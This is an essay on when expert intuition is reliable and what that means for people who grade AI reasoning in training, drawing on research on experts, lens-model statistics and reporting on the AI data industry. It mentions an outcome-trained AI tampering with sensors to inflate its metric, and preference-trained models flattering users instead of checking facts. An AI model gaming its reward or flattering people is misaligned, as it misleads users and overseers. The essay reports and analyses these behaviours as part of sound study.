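# When expert intuition can be trusted, and what this means for people who grade AI reasoning

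## Why AI training depends on people who can grade reasoning

Expert intuition is a quick judgment made by recognition, without explicit reasoning. An editor relies on it when she feels that a paragraph is wrong before she can find the fault. Psychologists have studied for decades when such judgments deserve trust. The question now matters for building AI because companies pay large numbers of people to judge the work of AI systems, including how well they reason, and use many of those judgments in training.

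Training here means adjusting an AI system so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Under outcome supervision, the score depends on the final result, such as whether a program ran or a forecast came true. Under process supervision, it depends on a judgment of the reasoning steps that led to the result. That judgment comes from a person, here called a grader, or from a model that learned from graders.

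Suppose an AI system advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. With outcome supervision, the developer waits for the returns on many decisions and strengthens whatever produced the profitable ones, and nobody needs to understand why they worked. With process supervision, an experienced manager reviews each proposal before anyone acts on it, perhaps with software that helps her examine it thoroughly, and the system learns to make proposals that look good to her in advance. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022) gave this example in a piece for Ought, a non-profit lab that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They also described a mixture, in which the system imitates choices that people made in advance and uses predicted long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good. They expected most real systems to fall somewhere between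 pure outcome supervision and pure process supervision.

### The case for judging the steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun start from a shortage of data. Outcome supervision needs many finished cases, and almost none exist for some of the work where help would be most valuable. Their list includes forecasts over decades (such as the long-term consequences of a vaccine), policy, institutional planning, and AI safety research. They write that gathering outcome data for such tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". For short tasks, the data arrives quickly; a company can find out within minutes whether a video kept someone watching. Developers who train only on outcomes should therefore expect systems that hold attention and win short arguments well before systems that can predict what a law will do in thirty years.

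Their remedy is to break a long task into short ones that a person can check. Suppose a woman wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. The system can define the question, search for candidate studies, and check whether each was a randomised trial, had participants like her, and has a tolerable risk of bias. It then discards the studies that fail and combines the rest. A grader can assess all these steps in an afternoon, although the supplements' effect on her health might take years to show.

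They also argue that process supervision is safer because a system that never trains on an outcome measure has no such measure to inflate. Developers can seldom write down everything they want, so when they train on outcomes they use a stand-in such as returns or user ratings. For a sufficiently capable system, inflating that measure may be easier than doing the work, for example by tampering with the sensors that report it or by corrupting an institution.

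This argument seems weaker than the one about missing data. Training can optimise for grades too, and it then favours whatever reasoning the grader likes, whether or not it is sound. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe the problem with outcome measures as a gap between what seems good and what is good, and graders can also mistake one for the other. Process supervision does remove the incentive to tamper with results, because the grade is given before anyone could do so. The rest of the protection depends on people understanding what each step is for and whether it achieves that.

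One commenter on the post doubted that developers would stick to process supervision, since they would face strong pressure to train the whole system on the final metric. The post partly concedes this, granting that training on a metric can almost always improve that metric, and that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and then abandoned them for systems trained end to end. In 2022, it described the contest between the two approaches as undecided.

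Outcome supervision has since done very well where a machine can check the answer. *Feeding the machine* (2025), a feature by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field for The Verge, describes how OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 became adept at mathematics and coding by trial and error, working towards correct solutions. A machine can test code by running it, but no comparable test exists for a legal brief or a consulting report. Dzieza and Field found that AI companies have fallen back on paying thousands of professionals to write out what a good job looks like in such fields. Much of what they write concerns the finished answer and not each step, so it is not strictly process supervision. But like someone grading steps, the professional has to judge an answer before anyone knows how it turned out.

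### Where the ability to grade would come from

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a good step from a bad one. Stuhlmüller and Byun give examples of people who clearly can. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field at the time.

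Nobody had deployed that telescope before or seen the toolmakers at work, so confidence in both cases rests on observed outcomes for the parts. Engineers understand a module largely because they have tested it or others like it. Geologists have compared magnetic dates with dates from other methods.

A strategy memo, by contrast, might predict that a rival firm will probably respond by cutting its prices. A grader may find this plausible, but she can't settle it with a rule of logic, and splitting it into smaller claims mostly yields more claims of the same kind. If she has seen many such predictions come true or fail, her sense of plausibility may be informative. Otherwise, it may only reflect what experienced people in her field tend to say, though it could feel much the same to her.

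Process supervision is most attractive where outcomes are scarce, but graders need outcomes to learn the job. This does not defeat the argument for process supervision, because graders can also draw on logic, settled facts and experience with similar problems. How much those sources help probably varies a good deal between fields.

### What training does with a grader's mistakes

A bad grade on a student's essay harms one student, but in AI training the harm spreads beyond the response that was graded. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of an AI system's responses, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. That model then scores the system's further attempts, and the system shifts towards whatever scores well.

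The grade that a response *x* receives can be written as

*g*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + *e*

where *q* is the true quality of the response, *b* is an error that graders share and that depends on some feature of the response, and *e* is a random slip that averages zero. Over many grades the slips cancel out, and the second model learns *q* + *b*. Suppose that graders are too easily impressed by a confident tone. A careful answer of quality 7 gains nothing from its tone and scores 7. A sloppier answer of quality 6 gains 2 points for confidence and scores 8. Training then makes the sloppier answer more common. Hiring ten times as many graders with the same weakness does not help, because it only gives the second model a more exact estimate of *b*. An error that is the same for every response does no harm of this kind, since a uniformly harsh grader leaves the ranking as it was.

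Dzieza and Field report what looks like this effect. Models trained on people's preferences tended to learn easy tricks, such as telling users they had made an excellent point, instead of harder habits, such as checking facts against reliable sources. When specialists were brought in as judges, the answers often sounded more expert but were still too unreliable to use. Because this is journalism rather than a controlled measurement, it doesn't show how large the problem is.

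### Who the graders are

The work has become an industry. Investors and insiders gave Dzieza and Field rough estimates that more than $10 billion was spent on training data in 2025, most of it by about five companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, social workers and other experts, and places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a wider workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

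People who grade AI reasoning have very different histories. A doctor with twenty years of practice has seen whether many of her patients got better, while a recent graduate has mostly seen marks on coursework. Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, for a project with a leading AI lab, requires current or recent master's study, or else a bachelor's degree from a prestigious institution and two to three years of relevant experience. Applicants have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and then take a short paid assessment. The work pays $50 to $60 an hour and consists of writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. The advertisement does not require applicants' past judgments to have proved correct, though few employers of any kind do.

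Much of the specialists' effort goes into rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring a response. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing them to designing a bar exam. In one example from an OpenAI medical benchmark, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The benchmark contains nearly 50,000 criteria. People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that one rubric can easily take ten hours or more. People in the data industry said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run.

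When responses are scored with a rubric, the expert's judgment goes into writing the criteria. The platform Outlier, in *how to write rubrics that teach ai to think*, advises writers to state their judgment so precisely that someone without their background could apply it. A scorer then only has to check, for example, whether the response mentions a defibrillator. This should make scores more consistent, but if the expert was wrong about what matters, every later use of the rubric repeats her error, however carefully the scorer works.

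The scorer is often another AI model. Developers calibrate this judge by showing it a few examples that people have scored, then test it by comparing its scores with human labels on a larger set. Using a model makes grading cheap enough to do on a very large scale. But a judge that reproduced the human scores perfectly would also reproduce the human mistakes, so the human graders' reliability still matters when a model does most of the grading.

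### What graders find out about their own work

The fullest account of how companies check graders covers lower-paid workers. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reproduces an article by Varsha Bansal of The Guardian, who spoke to ten current and former raters of Google's AI products employed through a contractor, GlobalLogic. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", some of whom had doctorates. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he said he had no knowledge of either.

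GlobalLogic checked these ratings by assigning the same case to a second rater. If the two disagreed, they met to settle on a score. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway such decisions. Even a well-run meeting would show only that two people agreed. The worker also said that guidelines changed too fast to enforce consistently, and that raters had no idea how their scores were used. Google replied that the ratings are one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. If so, these raters were helping to evaluate the systems more than to train them, but the conditions in which they made their judgments are still informative.

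Other accounts also describe graders being told little about how their work is assessed. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed data workers in China and Australia who did not know whether people or AI agents were assessing their output, and who had minimal rights to appeal an assessment. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the working conditions of American data workers. In a Verge feature excerpted by Longreads, Dzieza writes that each platform has its own "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

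None of these accounts describes a grader being told that an argument she approved later failed in court, or that a forecast she marked down came true. Secrecy makes such feedback less likely, since specialists also work under what Advisor Perspectives calls hefty non-disclosure agreements. There is least evidence about the best-paid specialists. Yang had spoken to only ten people, most of whom did general labelling such as drawing boxes on images. Some labs may give their senior graders far better feedback than reporters have been able to see.

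A grader could still be good at the job without any of this if she learned to judge such work elsewhere. Psychologists have found that expert intuition becomes reliable when the situation offers cues that stay valid and the expert has practised with prompt, clear feedback. Do the people who grade AI reasoning meet those conditions, either in grading or in their earlier careers?

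## When expert intuition becomes reliable

The idea that intuition is a form of recognition came from research on chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. As Richard Larrick and Daniel Feiler recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), masters thought of a few very good moves almost at once, while novices considered more moves, most of them worse. The masters did not win by calculating faster or further ahead. William Chase and Herbert Simon later asked players to recall a board they had seen briefly. Masters did better than novices when the position came from a real game, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that a master has learned to recognise a great many patterns, perhaps 50,000 to 100,000, along with good replies to them.

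Simon later turned this into a general definition. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein accept this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions failed, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuitions worked. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they agreed on most points.

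Klein's best-known subjects were commanders of firefighting crews. Most considered only one action before deciding, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised what sort of fire he faced, thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he moved on to another only if he couldn't fix the first. He could do this because he had more than a decade of fires to draw on, some real and some imagined.

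Nurses in neonatal intensive care are an even clearer case. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Two researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, asked them to recall particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a course for new nurses.

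The nurses' difficulty in explaining their judgments matters for rubrics because rubric writers have to put their own judgment into words. The nurses' cues could be stated only after trained interviewers looked for them. An expert who writes down what she thinks she looks for may leave out some of the cues she uses. Larrick and Feiler note that experts' reports of their own strategies are often incomplete and sometimes inaccurate.

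They also describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a written list of every symptom visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Reading the list first made residents more accurate but family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, presumably because the family doctors and dermatologists already had a routine that led them to the symptoms that mattered. A rubric is more selective than those lists, so its effect may differ, but written criteria that help inexperienced scorers could still make experienced ones less accurate.

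### Valid cues and practice with feedback

If intuition is recognition, there has to be something to recognise, and the expert must have had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein therefore set out two necessary conditions for skilled intuition:

- **A high-validity environment.** Cues that an observer could in principle identify have a stable relationship with later events, or with the results of possible actions.
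- **An adequate opportunity to learn it.** The person has practised for a long time, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

They expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually if both conditions hold, but a correct intuition is luck if either is missing.

Validity is a property of the situation and doesn't depend on whether anyone has noticed the cues. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs, even if a new recruit wouldn't recognize them. By contrast, if public information could predict a share's price next year, investors would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. Kahneman and Klein say that predictions about individual shares and long-term forecasts of political events are made in an environment of roughly zero validity, where the available cues leave the outcome effectively unpredictable. Some people will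 still be right several times in a row, and they are likely to mistake their luck for skill.

A valid environment can also be very uncertain. In poker, a player can bet correctly and lose the hand, but the same cues favour the same bets from one night to the next, so better judgment wins more money over time. Uncertainty does increase the amount of practice needed. If a certain bet wins 60% of the time, there is still about a one in four chance that it will lose more often than it wins in a run of 11, and a beginner could easily conclude that it is a bad bet. In a run of 101, the chance is about 2%. Something similar should apply to a grader learning to judge plans or forecasts. She will learn little from a few outcomes, even if they arrive promptly, because good plans sometimes fail.

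People can lack the opportunity to learn cues even when the cues are good. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters sent to a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding on the structural supports had been unexpectedly damaged. Hot steel behaves in highly regular ways, but the crews had not had a chance to learn how it behaves in those circumstances.

Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Forecasters estimate the chance of rain over the next 24 hours, find out within a day whether it rained, and repeat this for years using the same definition of rain. Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

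### Which occupations produce skilled judges

Psychologists had disagreed about experts partly because they were studying different kinds of experts. According to James Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992), researchers on judgment and decision-making had looked mainly at people who assess human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found their decisions flawed. Cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields such as physics and found experts better than novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the people they had studied. His review sorted occupations as follows.

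| Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

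The tasks that experts performed well were predictable and repetitive, gave feedback, and could be broken into parts. They also tended to involve things that stay the same. A grain inspector's sample will be the same tomorrow, and a laboratory can test it to check her judgment. An admissions officer has to predict how an eighteen-year-old will do over several years, and the student will change in that time, partly because of the college. Cues learned from one year's applicants may mean something different the next year, especially once applicants find out what the officer looks for.

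Grading AI reasoning meets these standards only in part. The text doesn't change while the grader reads it, she sees many similar items, and process supervision divides the problem into steps. But a step may concern something changeable, such as how a rival firm will respond to a price cut, and graders seem to receive little feedback of any kind.

The lists also depend somewhat on how researchers measured success. Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers who admire experts usually compare them with their peers, while sceptics often compare them with the best available statistical formula, which is a much stricter test. An experienced clinician who does better than a novice but worse than the formula could therefore count as an expert in one study and a failure in another.

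### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can be quick and clear and still mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings where this happens wicked environments. One of his examples, taken from the essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century physician known for spotting typhoid. The physician often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop the disease. He felt the patient's tongue to confirm it, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. Many of the patients he picked out did fall ill, because he had infected them.

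This physician saw many patients, made definite predictions, and soon learned whether they had come true, as an expert needs to. But his own examination was causing the outcomes, so he couldn't use them to judge whether his original impressions were any good. Each new case made him more confident and gave him another reason to keep touching tongues.

Larrick and Feiler apply the term to feedback that is ambiguous, delayed or distorted, whereas Kahneman and Klein reserve it for feedback that misleads. The narrower use seems more helpful for thinking about graders, because missing and misleading feedback cause different problems. A grader who never hears how an argument turned out has at least some reason to doubt herself. The domineering rater at GlobalLogic, who reportedly pushed colleagues into changing their scores, got a prompt and clear signal each time that he had been right, but he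 had produced that signal himself, as the physician had.

Feedback can mislead even when no one behaves badly. A hiring manager sees how the people she hires perform, but rarely learns how the candidates she rejected would have done. If nearly everyone she hires went to a famous university and most of them do well, she may credit the university, though the rejected candidates might have done just as well.

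### Skill in one task and confidence in the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear in the mixed column because they showed skill in some parts of their work and not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rainfall better than they predict hail.

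An expert can be skilled at answering one question about a subject and unskilled at answering another. A financial analyst can estimate what a company is worth, because earnings, investment and competition are informative about its value and analysts broadly agree on how to use them. But she can't reliably predict whether its shares will rise, because the price already reflects what other analysts know. Since both questions draw on the same knowledge, an outsider would probably expect her to be good at both, and she might expect that too.

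Credentials are an uncertain guide when companies recruit graders. A cardiologist who has followed thousands of patients through treatment may be an excellent judge of whether an AI system has interpreted a set of symptoms correctly. Her experience is much less relevant to judging a proposal to reorganise a hospital, though she knows far more about hospitals than most people. Even within cardiology, she may have learned a lot about what happens to patients in the first week and very little about what happens to them ten years later.

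Experts often can't tell where their skill runs out, and Kahneman had early evidence of this. In the 1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests, other observations and a personal interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would do in training and eventually in combat. The training school then sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no predictive value. The next time he assessed a candidate, he felt just as sure. He named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

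Kahneman was confident even though he knew the figures. According to Kahneman and Klein, such confidence persists because usually only one answer comes to mind, and nothing in the experience shows whether it came from skill or from a crude shortcut. A common shortcut is to answer an easier question than the one asked. When people are told that a student could read fluently at four, they readily guess her university grades, and they tend to guess grades about as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Similarly, a grader asked whether a forecast is sound could end up scoring how well informed it seems.

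Confidence also depends heavily on how consistent the evidence is, and much less on how good it is. If five paragraphs of an argument all rest on one weak assumption, they will be consistent with one another, and a reader may feel surer than after reading five independent pieces of evidence that partly conflict.

Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist questions outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein connect this with these professions' standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. If that is right, people learn how confident to be in much the same conditions in which they learn to be accurate. A grader's stated confidence would then be most informative where she is already likely to be accurate, which is where developers need it least. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% confident of a prediction are typically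 right about 70% of the time.

### Later evidence on practice

Kahneman and Klein drew their conclusions from existing studies, some of them their own. If they are right, practice should improve performance more where the task is predictable. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) provides the best-known evidence on this. It tested the claim, associated with the psychologist Anders Ericsson, that differences in performance largely reflect differences in deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance. It combined 88 studies, with 11,135 participants in total, and rated each activity for how predictable its environment was.

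| Predictability of the task | Example | Correlation between practice and performance | Share of variance in performance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Running | 0.49 | 24% |
| Medium | Fencing | 0.35 | 12% |
| Low | Handling an aviation emergency | 0.21 | 4% |

The share of variance is the square of the correlation. It measures how much of the difference between people goes along with differences in their hours of practice. Macnamara and colleagues had predicted this pattern, and it also fits Kahneman and Klein's account.

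However, it is only an indirect test of that account. The predictability ratings measured how much a situation can change while someone is acting in it, and how many actions are possible. Kahneman and Klein use "validity" to mean whether cues are related to outcomes. Running is predictable in the first sense but involves little of the kind of judgment graders make. An investor choosing shares may have weeks when little changes and still have no valid cues.

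The results by field look more discouraging for anyone who hires graders by years of experience. In the original analysis, practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. A later correction kept this order and put professions at 1%. But the result for professions is based on only seven correlations from 321 computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, so it can't show that practice is useless to a doctor or a lawyer.

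Critics have objected mostly to what the analysis counted as practice and as expertise. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* objects that the participants included middle-school pupils, first-year psychology students and middle-aged runners, while Ericsson's work concerned elite performers. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, argue that deliberate practice in the original sense is individual training directed by a qualified teacher, with immediate feedback and repeated attempts to correct errors. Hours in lectures or team training do not meet that description. They kept only studies of solitary or individually supervised practice aimed at a measurable, repeatable performance, which left 14 of the 157 correlations, none of them from the professions.

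Among those 14, the average correlation was 0.54, which explains 29% of the variance. Ericsson and Harwell then allowed for the fact that people misremember how much they practised and that performance varies from day to day. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 would mean perfectly reliable. They assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

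0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78

Squaring 0.78 gives 61%, so practice now appears to explain most of the variance. But this figure depends a good deal on the assumed reliabilities. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, point out that Ericsson had elsewhere put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher. With 0.8 for both measures, the figure falls to 46%. They also accuse Ericsson of changing his definition and rejecting studies he had once cited in his own favour. Their complaint seems fair on the evidence they present, but it doesn't show that the narrower definition is the wrong one to use.

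Two further replies affect how much weight to give the percentages. Harwell and Southwick, defending Ericsson, say that his theory never required practice to explain most of the variance. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* reports a study of 178 chess players in which practice was more than three times as strongly related to performance when it was highly individualised and high in quality as when it was average on both. But in Ericsson and Harwell's own 14 correlations, practice under a teacher did not predict performance significantly better than solitary practice without one.

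The argument about how much practice matters is unlikely to end soon, but most of it does not affect Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Neither side claims that time spent on a job is enough. Ericsson and Harwell describe a group of older expert pianists who had averaged 57,739 hours of solitary practice but played no better than a group of young experts who had averaged 17,927. The older pianists had spent much of the extra time maintaining skills they already had. Too few studies met the criteria of the reanalysis to test whether predictability makes the difference that Macnamara and colleagues reported. The evidence for that effect therefore comes from the larger, less strictly selected collection of studies, and almost none of it concerns people who judge arguments for a living.

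### The objection that grading is deliberate

A developer might object that this doesn't apply to grading. Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgments that come to mind automatically, often under time pressure. A grader has the response, a list of criteria and perhaps half an hour. She can look up facts, redo calculations and change her mind. Psychologists commonly distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking, and grading looks like the slow kind.

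If a step in a response multiplies 17 by 24, the grader can check it with a calculator instead of relying on intuition. The more of her work consists of checking such steps, the less her intuition matters.

Even when people think carefully, they work with what intuition supplies. A fire commander who imagines his plan step by step is thinking deliberately, but the plan came to him by recognition. Kahneman and Klein make the same point with an experiment. Asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people think of Mercedes and BMWs. Asked the same question about $30,000, they are more likely to think of a Volkswagen. They then estimate the average price deliberately, but from a sample of cars that the earlier question has skewed. Similarly, a grader who tries to list a plan's weaknesses will work from the ones that occur to her.

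She also has to notice that something needs checking. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would show that the total would then be $1.20, and that the right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones, even though they were quite capable of checking their answer.

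Experience may make such lapses more common in some ways. Larrick and Feiler describe how steps that a beginner carries out consciously become automatic with repetition, as in learning to drive. A grader is likely to be faster on her five-hundredth response than on her first, perhaps partly because she now recognises what she used to work out. If nobody has told her which of her earlier grades were mistaken, she may have learned to repeat those mistakes automatically.

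Finally, slow judgments need valid cues too. Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts from political experts, who could think for as long as they liked and still did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Without valid cues, deliberation gives people better arguments for their guesses but doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

So the objection holds for some steps but not others, often within a single task. The two kinds of step are closely mixed in the review of iron supplements that Stuhlmüller and Byun used to illustrate process supervision.

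| Step in the review | What a grader can check explicitly | What rests on a trained sense of what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Whether it specifies a dose, a group of people and an outcome | Whether this is the outcome that the woman should care about |
| Search for studies | Whether the system searched the databases it lists | Whether the search terms would miss an important group of studies |
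| Check for randomisation | Whether the methods section describes allocating people at random | Very little, unless the description is vague |
| Compare the participants with her | Their age, sex and iron levels at the start | Which differences would change the effect of iron |
| Assess the risk of bias | How many people dropped out, and whether they knew which pill they were taking | Whether those flaws could have produced the result |
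| Combine the results | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether the studies are similar enough to combine |

A careful graduate could do most of the work in the middle column without knowing how any medical finding turned out. The work in the right-hand column also involves some explicit reasoning, since a reviewer can explain why they think a 30% dropout rate is too high for a particular trial. But no rule settles how much weight such reasons deserve, and people mostly learn that by seeing which trials later proved misleading.

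Good work in the middle column does not make up for a mistake in the right-hand column. Suppose the woman is tired and wants to know whether iron would help, but the system reviews trials that measured only the iron in people's blood. Every study could be properly randomised and every sum correct. A grader who checked each step might give the review full marks, unless she noticed at the start that it answered a different question.

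## How predictability and consistency limit a grader's accuracy

Most graders will only partly meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Someone who scores business plans, for example, may have cues that weakly predict success and may have seen a few dozen plans through in an earlier career. Psychologists use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, to study how accurate such a judge could be. It separates the judge's own errors from those that nobody using the same cues could avoid. More recently, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the model to whether language models weigh evidence as organisations do.

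The grader has only cues to how a plan will turn out, such as the size of the market, the experience of the team, and how many of the cost estimates have a source. A researcher who later learns the results can fit two equations to the same plans, one to predict the grader's scores and one to predict the actual results. Each equation multiplies the cues by weights and adds them up, and the weights usually differ between the two.

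The lens model equation connects the two. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it in the form that Tucker published in 1964:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All five quantities are correlations, so 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

| Symbol | What it measures | How a researcher calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | The grader's accuracy | Correlate her scores with the results |
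| *G* | The match between her weights and the right ones | Correlate the predictions of the two equations |
| *R*ₑ | How predictable the results are from the cues | Correlate the results with the equation that predicts them |
| *R*ₛ | Her consistency | Correlate her scores with the equation that predicts them |
| *C* | Knowledge that the listed cues leave out | Correlate what the two equations fail to explain |

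*C* would be above zero if, for example, she knew that a supplier named in one plan was close to bankruptcy and no cue on the list covered suppliers. *R*ₑ is close to what Kahneman and Klein call validity, but narrower, because it counts only the listed cues. A low *R*ₑ may therefore mean that the outcome is unpredictable or that the list leaves out useful cues.

Suppose the grader has no such extra knowledge (*C* = 0), her weights are good (*G* = 0.8), and she is fairly consistent (*R*ₛ = 0.8). If the results are highly predictable, with *R*ₑ = 0.9, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58. If *R*ₑ is 0.3, her accuracy is about 0.19.

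| | Accuracy where *R*ₑ = 0.9 | Accuracy where *R*ₑ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader as she is | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| With perfect consistency | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| With perfect consistency and the right weights | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Training and clearer instructions might move a grader down a column, but only better cues or a more predictable task would move her from the right-hand column to the left. An ordinary grader on the predictable task is nearly twice as accurate as a flawless one on the unpredictable task. A company whose policy graders are less accurate than its mathematics graders therefore can't conclude that the policy graders are less able.

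The invented grader is close to average. Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper combines results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, accuracy was 0.55, match was 0.81, consistency was 0.80, predictability was 0.79 and *C* was only 0.05. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, object that earlier reviews did not properly correct for artefacts such as measurement error.

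The averages probably overstate how well people grade arguments. About three quarters of the laboratory tasks had only two or three cues, and an argument has many more. In tasks with more than three cues, the average match fell from 0.88 to 0.71.

Hiring experts may help less than one would hope. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the weights experts gave to cues matched the correct weights less closely than novices' did (0.68 against 0.83), but the experts also faced less predictable tasks. After adjustment for such differences, experts were more consistent than novices, but their weights were no closer to the correct ones. The comparison covers many unrelated tasks, so it is weak evidence about any one profession.

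### Models that beat the people they copy

People who rate AI systems can be inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on separate occasions. Perhaps people don't have real opinions about greetings, and a grader checking a calculation would surely be more consistent.

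Some of this inconsistency averages out over many graders, but apparently not all of it. When people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues could not tell which half was more accurate, because the data contain no correct answers. But a company that pools everyone's ratings will get a more lenient standard than one that drops its least consistent raters. Inconsistency is also easy to miss. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and standard metrics showed no change in the models trained on unstable labels.

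Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured how much inconsistency reduces a judge's accuracy. In data that Paul Meehl had collected, 29 clinical psychologists judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic, using only the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg then fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings. The equation contained only the weight that the psychologist seemed to give to each scale, and no information about the patients' actual diagnoses.

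For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the equation copied from their judgments was more accurate than they were. This mostly held when Goldberg built the equations on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, where they were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. He attributed this to psychologists applying their strategies unevenly because of boredom, fatigue or distraction. The equation applies the same strategy consistently, which amounts to raising *R*ₛ to 1. Kahneman and Klein consider this the only plausible explanation.

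The improvement was small, however. The typical psychologist's accuracy was 0.28 and the typical equation's was 0.31. The lens model equation shows where the rest was lost:

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.29

This matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding. The psychologists were fairly consistent (0.77). They lost more accuracy because their weights were only moderately good (0.68) and because the test predicted the diagnosis weakly (0.46). Even the best possible weights would have left accuracy at 0.46. A formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44.

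Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical equation, because their individual fluctuations partly cancelled. A company that can afford several graders per response might therefore do better by averaging their scores than by modelling one of them. Averaging is expensive because every grader has to judge every case, and it doesn't remove mistakes the graders share.

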